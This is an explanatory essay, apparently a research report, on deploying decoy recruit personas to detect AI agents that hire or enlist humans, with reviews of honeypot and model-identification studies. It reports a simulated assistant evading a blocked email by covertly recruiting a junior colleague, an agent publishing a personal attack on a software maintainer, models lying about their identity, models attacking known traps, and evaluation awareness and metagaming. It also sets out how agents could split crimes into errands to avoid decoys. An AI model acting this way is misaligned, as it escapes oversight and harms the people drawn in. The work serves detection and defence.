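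Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services on RentAHuman for $5 an hour soon after it opened. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him, so he began applying for work. He got no answer about a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

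His last job was to put up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, but his contact changed the meeting place while he was on the way, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had been advertising for AI start-ups. Two days on a newly opened site is limited evidence, but Wilkins, a Futurism correspondent, concluded from it that agents can't manage workers. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

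One of the two researchers also tried a task, which was to follow an Instagram page. He did so and sent a screenshot with his application, but the poster gained the follower without accepting the application or paying him. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer writes that he learned while registering on the site that tasks weren't available in his country.

Journalists also questioned how much of the hiring was real. Futurism reported that would-be workers overran the site at first while the agents could not be found, and that the typical job later became holding up signs in public. One man in Tokyo held a sign saying that an AI had hired him to hold it. According to Artificial Studio (2026), an AI company's blog, the journalist Eva Wolfangel investigated for the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and disputed that bots were doing the hiring. This account is second-hand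 and comes from a company with products to sell, but it fits what Rogers found.

RentAHuman has since become a more ordinary business. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it in spring 2026, says in its profile *RentAHuman* that the company has a team of three, collects data for AI and robotics companies, and has experimented with an AI-managed laundromat. The site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, now claims more than 787,000 profiles and advertises sign campaigns, user testing and data collection. It presents hiring by AI agents as one of several options.

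### Crimes divided into errands

Krook argues that an agent could use sites like this to commit a crime through people who don't know they are taking part. He imagines a user who tricks an agent into planning a terrorist attack. The agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage, find out where a big sports event will take place and buy tickets. Each task is legal, and nobody who does only one can see the plan.

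English law already deals with unwitting helpers through the doctrine of the "innocent agent", which holds the person who knew about the crime responsible. Krook retells an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder because only he knew about the poison.

This works well when a criminal uses the AI, since the user is then in Saunders's position and the chat logs may prove it. It fails when the agent chose the crime. In Krook's example, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and it hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the law can't put a model on trial. The workers are guilty only if they knew, although deliberately avoiding the truth might count as knowledge. There may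 then be nobody to convict, which philosophers call a "responsibility gap".

The gap may be narrower than this suggests, because some offences require only recklessness, and giving an agent a credit card and an open-ended goal might count as reckless. Krook wants the law to go further and hold users and workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. That would encourage workers to ask questions, but it could also punish the people who knew least about the plan. Someone who buys a backpack for a stranger, for example, has little reason to suspect a bomb.

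Splitting a crime into separate tasks also removes the evidence that a decoy recruit is supposed to collect. Privet Bot told the reporters' persona to make a Molotov cocktail, and anyone reading the transcript could see the crime. The lawyer in JURIST describes how an AI agent could have someone followed without asking any worker to follow him. One worker would note when he leaves a building in the morning, a second would photograph an address he visits in the afternoon, and a third would record which car is parked outside a house at night. A decoy hired for one of these jobs would record only a request for a lawful errand.

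Two linked errands would reveal more than a single errand, but decoys would rarely get both. Suppose an agent gives five errands to five workers picked at random, and one worker in 100 is a decoy. The chance that at least one errand reaches a decoy is about 5 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about one in 1,000. The marketplace can see all five offers, so it is much better placed to notice the pattern, unless the agent spreads them over several accounts or sites.

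Payments might still help identify whoever is behind the errands. The lawyer found that RentAHuman handled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which are usually tied to a name. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) warns that agents could instead pay through smart contracts, programs that release cryptocurrency automatically when someone meets their conditions. Someone selling computing power this way might never learn that the buyer was an AI.

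### Encouragement from a chatbot

Chatbots can also influence people without paying them. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin. "I'm impressed," it replied. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and when he doubted he could get in, it told him he could. Police caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook says this happened at Buckingham Palace). The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for what he did.

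Krook thinks a person who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts accept even a few approving words as encouragement. But Chail wasn't recruited in the usual sense, because the plan was his and the chatbot agreed with it, much as the Postal Service's invented pen pal "mirrored" whatever interests Keith Jacobson expressed. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the chatbot had any goal that the Queen's death would serve.

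A decoy would have trouble detecting this kind of influence, because it would have to supply the criminal plan itself. Krook describes such a test, in which the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots tested gave help, such as advice on targets and weapons, in more than half of their responses. The test measured how readily chatbots assist people who already want to do harm, but not whether any chatbot would initiate contact with such people.

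Extremist groups could use the same models to write to possible recruits in bulk. There is little public evidence that any group has yet automated its recruitment conversations, as opposed to its propaganda.

### Human allies in a simulation

The clearest example of an AI seeking human help against its operator's wishes comes from an experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The experiment placed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional version of Anthropic as "Atlas", an office assistant. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new model. It raised the problem with the evaluations lead, the team lead and finally senior management, who told it to drop the matter.

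After the launch, the evaluations lead resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its private reasoning, it then made a list headed "Human allies". The best prospect on the list was Jenny, a junior researcher who was "scared but possibly willing to act". Atlas sent her a link to the evidence, told her that researchers elsewhere were relying on the false result, and promised her every document it had if she decided to act. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said, "I'm not asking you to be a whistleblower." When she agreed to post a question in a channel that outside researchers could read, Atlas drafted it for her.

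Another AI played Jenny and everyone else, following a detailed scenario. The researchers had told it never to suggest contacting outsiders, so Atlas came up with the idea of working through Jenny. But they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they could not reliably count how often models coached someone like this. They found similar or more overt behaviour in some runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

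In a related incident outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. Without recruiting anyone, the agent tried to change his mind by publishing a personal attack on him.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, since workers often can't tell who hired them and a single errand may look harmless. A case might also go unnoticed if an AI system recruits the way Atlas did. Atlas offered no money and turned to a colleague who already trusted it and had written to it first, so a decoy recruit on a job site would not have heard from it.

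## Using decoy recruits to detect recruitment by AI

An AI system looking for human helpers might hire a persona posing as someone willing to do odd jobs. Whoever runs the persona would then have a record of the tasks the system requested. The idea grew out of a broader proposal to set traps across the internet for "rogue" agents, meaning AI agents outside anyone's control. The traps would offer things that are very useful to such agents but of little use to businesses and individuals, such as servers for rent from a data centre that never checks customers' identities.

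Supporters of the proposal want crude traps for simple agents, well-hidden ones for more capable agents, and a dashboard that combines the results into a "threat barometer". Operators would build it while rogue agents are still rare, to learn the normal level of activity. A jump in that level a week after a company released a new model would be a reason to examine the model closely. A later suggestion extended the traps to an AI that tries to act in the physical world, for instance by hiring people to work in a laboratory, in which case the trap would be a decoy recruit.

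One objection is that an AI might hire people only in the last step of its plan, when it is already too powerful to stop. The most dangerous systems might also recognise the traps or not need recruits, and public discussion of the traps may end up in the text used to train new models. Supporters answer that weaker agents will probably come first and are worth catching, and that an agent trying to avoid traps has to spend time and money doing so. This defence is reasonable, but it means that although a high barometer reading would be alarming, a low one would show only that clumsy agents are rare.

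A decoy recruit can give useful warning only if four things are true:

1. An AI recruiter has to approach strangers.
2. It does so in places where someone can put decoys.
3. The operator can tell its approaches from those of humans and ordinary bots.
4. Someone can act on an alert.

### Whether an AI would need strangers

An assistant that already works with people can ask them for help, as Atlas did with a junior colleague in the simulated company. Many more people talk to a popular chatbot every day, and some of them are fond of it. It could ask one of them for a favour in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

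An agent running on a rented server without its developer's knowledge has no colleagues and perhaps no users. It could still rent computing power or buy software online without recruiting anyone. It would need people mainly for what software can't supply, such as physical labor, a face for a video call, a legal identity or access to a building. Decoys are therefore better suited to finding agents that have escaped supervision than to catching an assistant that misbehaves inside a company.

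An escaped AI agent would mainly need money, servers and someone to sign for things. Personas that offer these are the most likely to be approached, but mostly by criminals, who want them too. Heiner García, for example, offered a North Korean recruiter the use of an American's identity and laptop, which would also be close to ideal bait for an escaped agent. It is hard to find bait that would attract such an agent but not humans, though it is easy to imagine some for a very capable AI.

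### Placing the decoys

On a site such as RentAHuman, agents mostly post tasks and people apply for them, so a decoy recruit usually has to apply too. The median offer there drew 29 applications, and a decoy competing with 29 equally attractive applicants would have a 1 in 30 chance of getting the job. An operator can improve those odds by asking for less money or promising to start at once, but a decoy that gets a job takes it from a real person.

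Agents may also search the profiles and write to people directly. Suppose a site has 500,000 profiles, of which 500 are decoys, and an AI recruiter picks people at random. The chance that it reaches at least one decoy is about 2 percent if it writes to 20 people and about 18 percent if it writes to 200. A recruiter that sends thousands of messages will almost certainly reach a decoy, so decoys will mostly expose recruiters that message people in bulk.

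Many platforms also forbid accounts with false identities. Intelligence agencies use them despite this, as Berlin's does on Facebook and Instagram, but a university or charity that broke the rules could lose its accounts and face a legal claim. The platform's filters would also remove some decoys, and those left by chance would be an unrepresentative sample for any estimate. The simplest solution is for the platform to run the decoys itself or let a research team do so, though more people would then know which accounts are fake.

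### Traps for AI hackers

The closest working systems look for AI agents that break into computers. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began running one in 2024. It put deliberately vulnerable servers on ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some of them sensitive-sounding names, and listed them on search engines that hackers use (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*).

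Each server contained prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI model will read. They appeared in the login message, in some files and in the output of common commands. Ordinary attack scripts can't understand these instructions, so any attacker that followed one was either a person or an AI model. Reworr and Volkov used response time to distinguish between the two. In their own tests, agents based on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needed several seconds to read and type. Response time alone would not have been enough, because ordinary attack scripts were even faster.

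In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight possible AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably human, because it often took more than ten seconds between commands, although it obeyed a hidden instruction. Another had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests, but did not reveal its instructions when prompted to. The result suggests that AI hackers were rare at the time, at least among attackers targeting openly exposed servers. Reworr and Volkov planned to extend the system to social media and email, which would have brought it closer to detecting recruiters.

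Neither test would transfer well to recruitment now. An AI recruiter can defeat the speed test by waiting a few minutes before replying, as people do. Newer models also recognise hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a published injection on agents running five models and asked each agent to report which model it was. None of the 30 runs produced a true name. The agents did send something to the reporting address 27 times, such as a blank message or an invented name, so an injection can still show that the attacker understands language. But the agents also identified the injection as an attempt to manipulate them, and in more than half of the runs the researchers could fairly judge, they went on to call the server a trap.

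### Identifying the model behind an approach

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made identification a step toward the agent's goal. One of their traps is a fake server that holds passwords and keys for electrical substations. To open a session, the agent has to state which model it runs on, which the server presents as a normal technical requirement. The agent then has to write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change, before it receives the keys.

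These steps give the defender two kinds of evidence, the model's stated name and the wording of the documents. The models often give a false name at first, and 13 of the 15 tested gave the name of the same discontinued version of Claude at some point. The server rejects known false names, and the defender takes the first plausible one that remains. Each model also has habits of wording, which Pasquini and colleagues call its "accent". Software counts runs of two to five characters in the documents and compares the pattern with samples from known models.

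Two traps collected both the name and the writing. On these, the name alone identified the model correctly in 88 and 90 percent of runs, the writing alone in 45 and 54 percent, and the two together in 91 and 92 percent. The researchers also told agents running six of the models to give a particular false name whenever asked.

| Evidence used | Correct without instructions to lie | Correct when told to lie |
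|---|---|---|
| Stated name, or writing if there is no valid name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing only | 81% | 77% |
| Stated name if the defender has samples from that model, otherwise writing | 100% | 79% |

Lying ruined the first method but hardly affected identification from writing. The figures for writing probably overstate how well it works, because the software already had samples of each of these models doing the same task. A liar could also name a model for which the defender has samples, and the method in the last row would then treat the claim as true.

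Another trap identifies an agent's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. It leaves three credentials in a log, each in a different format. Some harnesses blank out part of a password before the model sees it, so the defender can tell which harness is in use from the form in which the credential comes back. The trap also delays an answer for 150 seconds and records when the caller gives up. Using these and similar clues, the defender could pick the right harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. A small public deployment has since recorded real attacks, including one by an agent whose model and harness were both missing from the original tests.

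A decoy recruit has one advantage over a fake server, which is that the recruiter has to write to him in prose. The persona can ask for more of it naturally, for example by saying he wants the job, its pay and its purpose in writing before he takes a day off. But the agents in these experiments had orders to attack the server and would do some paperwork to get its keys, whereas a recruiter with 29 other applicants may pick one who asks fewer questions. Messaging apps would also hide most of the clues about the harness.

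Even certain identification of the model that wrote a message would not show whether a person or the AI decided to make the approach. A fraudster who uses a model to write his messages produces the same style as a misaligned agent running on that model. Knowing the model does help investigators work out which company might hold more evidence. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company could search its records for the message that the decoy received and read the instructions and reasoning that led to it, which would be strong evidence of whose idea the approach was. Investigators would go to the wrong company if they believed a false model name, and if someone runs the model on their own machine, there may be no company with records.

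### Twenty approaches in a million

Suppose a network of decoys receives 1,000,000 approaches in a year, and 20 of them come from the kind of AI the operators are looking for. Suppose also that their detector flags 90 percent of the approaches from such AI (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others (its false positive rate).

The detector finds 18 of the 20. It also flags 0.1 percent of the remaining 999,980 approaches, which is about 1,000. Of roughly 1,018 alerts, fewer than 2 percent are real. The share improves quickly if the AI approaches become more common or the detector makes fewer mistakes:

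| AI approaches per million | False positive rate of 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 200 | 15% | 64% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 95% | 99% |

A thousand false alerts may be tolerable. If each takes two hours to check, one analyst could check them all in about a working year, which is worth doing to find even one AI system that is secretly hiring people. The 18 real alerts might also come from a single system and share a payment account or a turn of phrase, so finding one would lead analysts to the rest.

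Two more hours with the same chat may not show whether an alert is real. A second check helps a lot if it uses different evidence. A check that kept 90 percent of the real alerts and 1 percent of the false ones would leave about 16 real alerts and 10 false ones. Payment records or a model company's logs might make such a check possible, but decoy operators usually have neither.

False alerts are a bigger problem for the threat barometer, which relies on the number of alerts rather than their details. Even with no AI recruiter, the dashboard would show about 1,000 alerts a year. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 32, so a year with 1,018 alerts would look normal. The AI would have to make about 70 approaches to raise the total by twice the usual variation.

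This also assumes that everything else stays constant. After a company releases a popular model, many people will use it for ordinary errands and scams, so false alerts will rise too. A jump in alerts in the week of a release, which supporters of the barometer hope to see, would be hard to interpret without reading individual cases.

All the figures in this example are invented, and the real ones may be worse. The Palisade servers recorded about one possible agent per million interactions, but this isn't a share of attackers, because a single attacker can account for thousands of interactions. Pasquini and colleagues could measure accuracy because they ran the attacks themselves. Nobody can yet measure accuracy for recruitment by a misaligned AI outside a laboratory, because there is no confirmed case to test a detector on. Operators could test with simulated recruiters, but they would then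 be measuring how well they detect their own simulations.

### AI personas in police hands

American police already buy AI-run personas from Massive Blue, but use them to look for human suspects rather than AI recruiters. The product, Overwatch, first scans public social media for possible suspects. 404 Media found that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it, and that its targets included "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists as well as suspected drug and human traffickers.

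The best-known customer for Overwatch's AI personas is Pinal County, Arizona. According to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, the county signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas and round-the-clock monitoring. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with an anti-human-trafficking grant. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars and reports that the sheriff had made no arrests after six months, although his office was pursuing an arson lead.

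Outsiders had little more than six months of arrest results by which to judge the undercover programme, although that is a short time and intelligence can be useful without an arrest. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then a county supervisor, asked how the programme worked, the chief deputy told him the details were "essentially trade secrets". The county rejected the journalist Jason Koebler's request for its training material and presentations on Overwatch, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*. Massive Blue would not say which departments used the product or how many arrests it had helped to produce.

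The publicity did not stop companies from offering AI personas to police. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) discussed one company that was offering them to departments across the country, and whether this threatened free speech. Someone planning a lawful protest may say less if the enthusiastic student in the group chat could be an AI persona run by police.

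Police have had clearer results when a person handles the conversation. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes officers in Connecticut who use AI to look like minors. In the case of the school maintenance worker, AI seems to have supplied only a picture. Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's account of an affidavit, reports that an officer in Livonia created a dating profile for "Caleb" with an AI-generated photograph and no stated age. According to the affidavit, the man wrote first, and he expressed sexual interest after the officer, posing as Caleb, said he was 15.

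The police then looked up his phone number in a commercial database, ran his face through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, and used Flock, a network of cameras that read number plates. These methods rely on the suspect having a face, a phone and a car, so they could help police find a person who uses AI to recruit, but not an AI agent acting on its own.

Acting on an alert about such an agent would require a company's cooperation. A model developer could suspend the agent's account, a hosting company could preserve and then shut down the server, and a payment company could freeze the money. Without an agreement with any of them, a honeypot operator may have to send 1,000 uncertain warnings to a public complaints address. Operators should therefore work out who will receive an alert, and how strong it must be for the recipient to act, before building the personas.

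### When bait creates the behaviour

Suppose a user tells an agent to send a parcel abroad as cheaply as possible. While the agent is comparing couriers, a decoy recruit offers to carry the parcel himself and skip the customs form. If the agent accepts, the decoy has recorded an AI hiring a person to break the law, but the decoy suggested breaking it. The result shows that the model will accept such an offer, but it would be a mistake to add it to a count of AI recruiters, because it doesn't show that the model was looking for one.

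The Canadian rule about offers is useful here even though the agent won't be put on trial. The persona should say only that he is available and needs money, and leave it to the agent to suggest skipping the customs form. Personas that advertise a willingness to break rules will get more approaches, but the extra ones will be harder to interpret.

Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI's case without the bait, which nobody could do for the Newburgh defendants. If the developer has the agent's instructions and history, it could start the same agent 100 times with the decoy's offer and 100 times without it. If the agent sought unlawful help in 30 runs with the offer and one without it, it would mostly have been responding to the bait. The bait would hardly matter if the agent sought such help in 30 runs with the offer and 28 without it. The test requires the developer's cooperation. It also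 requires the agent to behave as it did in the original case, which it might not do if it could tell it was being tested.

Decoys can also mislead when several organisations use AI personas at once. One of the Overwatch characters was an "external recruiter for protests". If it wrote to a researcher's decoy recruit, the researcher would correctly conclude that an AI was trying to enlist people for political action, but might never learn that the police were running it. Two automated personas could keep talking for weeks, each collecting evidence against the other. The FBI has mistakenly investigated its own online identities, and software makes that mistake much easier to repeat. Operators could prevent this by sharing a confidential list of personas, but anyone who stole the list could avoid every decoy on it.

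### The people who contact decoys

In the example of a million approaches, almost none of the messages come from the AI the operators are looking for. Many will come from fraudsters, and others from small employers, lonely people, or workers looking for a colleague to share a job. These people will tell the persona their names, prices and troubles, and the operator will have a copy. An honest employer who hires a decoy to deliver flowers may lose a customer when nobody turns up.

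Mistakes are much more serious when police act on them. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that a Florida deputy arrested an innocent man. He and his family told the newspaper that the experience was "life-ruining". A detector that produces 1,000 false alerts a year gives police 1,000 chances to make such a mistake, so an alert alone should never justify an arrest or a search.

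Automated personas carry additional risks. Overwatch's characters include a shy 14-year-old boy and women who sell sex, and trafficking victims may write to them. Criminal Legal News asks what happens if a persona tells a victim or a suspect to kill themselves, as other chatbots have done, and whether officers could leave some messages out of the record. A human operator who reads messages before they are sent would reduce the first risk, and a complete log that the police can't alter would deal with the second.

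Most of the harm to bystanders comes from operators keeping and using what bystanders write. Operators can limit this harm by deleting ordinary conversations after a few weeks, returning any payment, and having the persona politely turn down work instead of accepting a job and disappearing. If a lawful errand seems worth following up, someone can carry it out.

### Who should have the authority

Police are not well suited to running decoys to detect AI recruiters. Their powers depend on suspecting a person of a crime, but a misaligned agent may hire people for lawful errands. British officers would also be unsure at first whether the rules on covert sources apply, because those rules exist to protect people from false relationships, and an officer can't tell whether a stranger is a person until the two have talked for some time. The safe course is to get authorisation as if every stranger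 were human, which most will be.

Private researchers can start more quickly, but they can't demand payment records, and usually nobody has to approve their work. Working this way can cause harm. Some law enforcement officials told Watford that groups of civilians who pose as children online put public safety at risk, and state governments are struggling with how to respond. A researcher who publishes transcripts to prove that AI recruiters exist could similarly expose innocent people.

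Model developers and marketplaces can act on what they find, but a developer may not want to announce that its model has been hiring people. The most workable arrangement may be a public body with technical staff that runs a modest number of decoys with the platforms' permission. It would not need the power to arrest anyone, since it could pass evidence of human crime to the police. It could pass evidence about a model to the model's developer, with a deadline for telling the public.

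The people who approve the money for a decoy programme must also be able to see its results. In Pinal County, the trafficking grant paid for a product whose maker also offered it for use against protesters, and an elected supervisor could not find out how it worked. A programme can keep its personas secret and still publish how many it runs, how many people contacted them, how many alerts were false and how long it keeps the messages. Berlin's intelligence agency, for example, has published the number of its accounts on each large platform.

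### Other ways to notice an AI recruiter

#### Monitoring by model companies

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check the model's private reasoning and the user's requests for signs of recruitment. Anyone monitoring Atlas's private reasoning could have seen its list of allies and stopped the message to its colleague, while a decoy could have learned of the plan only if Atlas had chosen the decoy as a recruit. The user's requests are the best evidence of whether a person or the model had the idea of recruiting.

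Monitoring has the same problem with rare events as decoys do. A company that checks a billion conversations with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent gets a million false alerts. But it can run a second and third check, because it has evidence that isn't available through a decoy. Monitoring fails when a model hides its purpose from the monitor, or when someone runs an openly available model on private machines. Decoys are most valuable in the second case, since they don't depend on anyone's logs.

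#### Screening by marketplaces

A marketplace sees every task on its site, including those that no decoy applied for. It can refuse obviously abusive tasks, such as attending an interview as someone else or passing on a login code, no matter who posted them. It can also require software to identify itself as software. RentAHuman could have used its own records to correct its misleading "human" labels.

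Requiring a verified person or company behind each agent's account is harder to evade than rules about wording, which an agent can get around by describing a login code as "a number I'm expecting". The requirement gives investigators somebody to question, and an agent acting without its operator's knowledge risks alerting that operator when the bill arrives. It would burden honest users, and people who dislike it might move to a site with looser rules, but it needs no deception and works even when the errand looks harmless.

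#### Reports from people who are approached

Real people greatly outnumber decoys. On the imaginary site with 500,000 profiles, an AI recruiter that wrote to 200 people had an 18 percent chance of reaching one of the 500 decoys. If each person it wrote to had a 2 percent chance of reporting the message, the chance of at least one report would be about 98 percent. Real workers also already have histories, friends and bank accounts, which an operator would have to invent for a decoy.

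Workers will report only what seems strange to them, and a request to photograph a building for $10 may not. Many would worry that reporting could lose them work or mean admitting they had already done something questionable. A useful reporting channel would let people forward a conversation within a minute, tell them what happened to their report, and promise not to use an honest report to punish a minor mistake. It would also receive many false alarms about rude customers and clumsy but harmless bots.

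Decoys work well alongside reports from workers. A worker who has received a worrying offer could let investigators take over the conversation, as German officers did in the chat that helped to reveal a planned Islamist attack. The recruiter would already have chosen the worker, so investigators would not need to design bait. They would also start with a suspicious conversation instead of having to search for one among many ordinary ones.

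## Whether an AI recruiter would recognise decoys

If an AI recruiter recognises a decoy, it will probably stop replying, and the decoy's operator will learn nothing. Avoiding decoys reliably takes three abilities. The recruiter has to notice that a particular candidate may be fake, act on that suspicion by dropping him, and change the way it recruits because any candidate may be fake. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might write in its private reasoning that a candidate seems too good to be true and then hire him anyway, or stop recruiting strangers without being able to identify any particular decoy.

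Researchers have tested AI models on all three, but only with fake files, passwords and servers. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with fake people. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, and one of these, Tracebit, sells decoys.

### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

For *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 AI models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files and web server logs, and asked each model to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. According to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the models made 10,962 decisions, which works out at three per model for each snapshot. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 47 human red-teamers (people who attack systems to test them) from an earlier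 study.

The models attacked the traps 78.5 percent of the time and the humans 37 percent. Even the most cautious model attacked them 61 percent of the time. When a model had named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked it in 73 percent of cases and avoided it in only 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 saw a web server with an absurdly old version number, wrote that it might be a honeypot but was "worth probing", and marked it for attack. Models that recognised more traps weren't noticeably better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98 percent and attacked 73 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10 percent and attacked 68 percent.

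The models chose more traps than the humans mostly because they marked more lines to attack. They also found 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, against 44 percent for the humans. If the two kinds of rate are comparable, the models chose traps about as often as real weaknesses, and the humans chose traps only slightly less often than real weaknesses, so neither group was good at telling them apart.

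A wrong mark also had no consequences for the models. As hrbrmstr notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026), each model answered a single prompt, without tools or memory, so nothing happened after it fell for a decoy. The human red-teamers risked nothing either, but they brought habits from work in which being noticed matters. Unlike these models, an AI recruiter that expected a decoy to get its account closed would have a reason to act on its suspicions.

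The experiment also found that human red-teamers attacked real weaknesses 22 percent less often when there was deception nearby, but that deception had no significant effect on the models. An AI recruiter could similarly hire a decoy and nine real workers on the same afternoon, in which case the decoy would collect evidence but wouldn't protect the workers.

### Decoys an agent never looks at

An agent can avoid a decoy without suspecting anything. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock database whose real weakness was a page that leaked the key to its records, and placed decoys beside it. In both sessions that had decoys, a small AI model found the key and exported the records in six requests without opening a decoy. Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent with an easier way to its goal may never open a decoy.

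Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, then replaced the real key with a fake one, putting the trap on the agent's route. An even smaller model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. In another 20 sessions, Ghifiardi closed the leak without setting a trap. The model exported no records in either set, so the trap exposed the attacker but gave no extra protection. Both models were far weaker than the leading companies' products, and Ghifiardi's instructions told the smaller one where to look.

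An AI agent that needs someone to collect a parcel may ask its user's brother and never open a job site. If no recruiter contacts a decoy, the reason may therefore be that the recruiter did not need him.

Harmless agents can set off decoys too. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, an agent with legitimate access had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one, and the system cut it off. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) warns that a company's own approved coding agents will eventually set off its decoys. As more legitimate work passes to software that tries whatever looks useful, security teams' common assumption that only intruders touch decoys becomes less safe.

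### Telling an agent to expect decoys

Tracebit has tested how agents behave when they know there may be decoys. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, describes a benchmark in which ten models made 951 attacks on a test account on Amazon's cloud service. The account contained "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when anyone touches them. In 95.9 percent of the runs in which a model gained administrator access, a canary had already alerted the defender. When the researchers told models that deception might be present, the share of runs that ended in full compromise fell from 20 to 3 percent.

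This seems to contradict Honeyquest, where suspicion made little difference to what models did. hrbrmstr considers the conflict the most interesting practical question in the research and lists several possible causes, including the test environment, the prompts and the types of decoy. A plausible explanation is that Tracebit's agents had a long task to do and were warned in their instructions. A model may take a warning from its user as an order to be careful, but mention its own passing suspicion without acting on it.

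A briefing can also improve recognition. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified honeypots in 97 percent of cases when it was briefed and 19 percent when it was not.

The lower success rate of Tracebit's warned agents doesn't show that they got better at recognising decoys. They may have avoided real targets as well, as agents did in a later Tracebit study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). The researchers planted a fake security report describing the real targets as decoys. With four of the seven models tested, runs that reached any objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched.

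The report was one of nine deceptions in the study. When the researchers used all nine together, the four models reached no objective in 40 runs. OpenAI's Astra still reached one in 8 runs out of 10, though its runs lasted an average of 81 minutes instead of 9, including time spent on decoys. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, an admission against its commercial interest. The study had about ten runs per model in each condition and a two-hour limit, so it can't show how well Astra would have done with more time.

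Applied to recruitment, these results suggest that a warned AI recruiter might turn away many real people along with the decoys. Jihadist forums similarly became less useful for recruitment as their members grew suspicious of one another. The most capable models, which a sting operator would most want to catch, may turn away far fewer real people when they are cautious.

### Mistaking tests for reality and reality for tests

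Developers already measure "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, which is close to recognising a decoy. Evaluators look for it mainly by reading the model's private reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found remarks about being tested in 43 percent of samples from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast also reports a figure of 41.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

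The numbers don't rise steadily, and they include only awareness that a model expresses in writing. Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rate may be higher. Transformer also reports Apollo's conclusion that this awareness made Apollo's tests of the model less useful.

Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour hard to interpret. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would attack something outside its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may have been better behaved, or it may have recognised the test. Similarly, if no AI recruiter contacts a decoy, the operator can't tell whether AI recruiters recognised the decoy or weren't trying to recruit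 anyone.

An AI recruiter could evade a sting without deciding that the candidate is fake, so even a perfect persona would not prevent it. The recruiter might think that the candidate is probably genuine but that someone may read the conversation later, and so ask him only for lawful errands. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a model has been given.

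However, laboratory tests are probably easier to recognise than personas, because a test may consist entirely of invented companies and colleagues. A persona appears on a real job site with real payments and thousands of real users, so most of what the recruiter sees is genuine.

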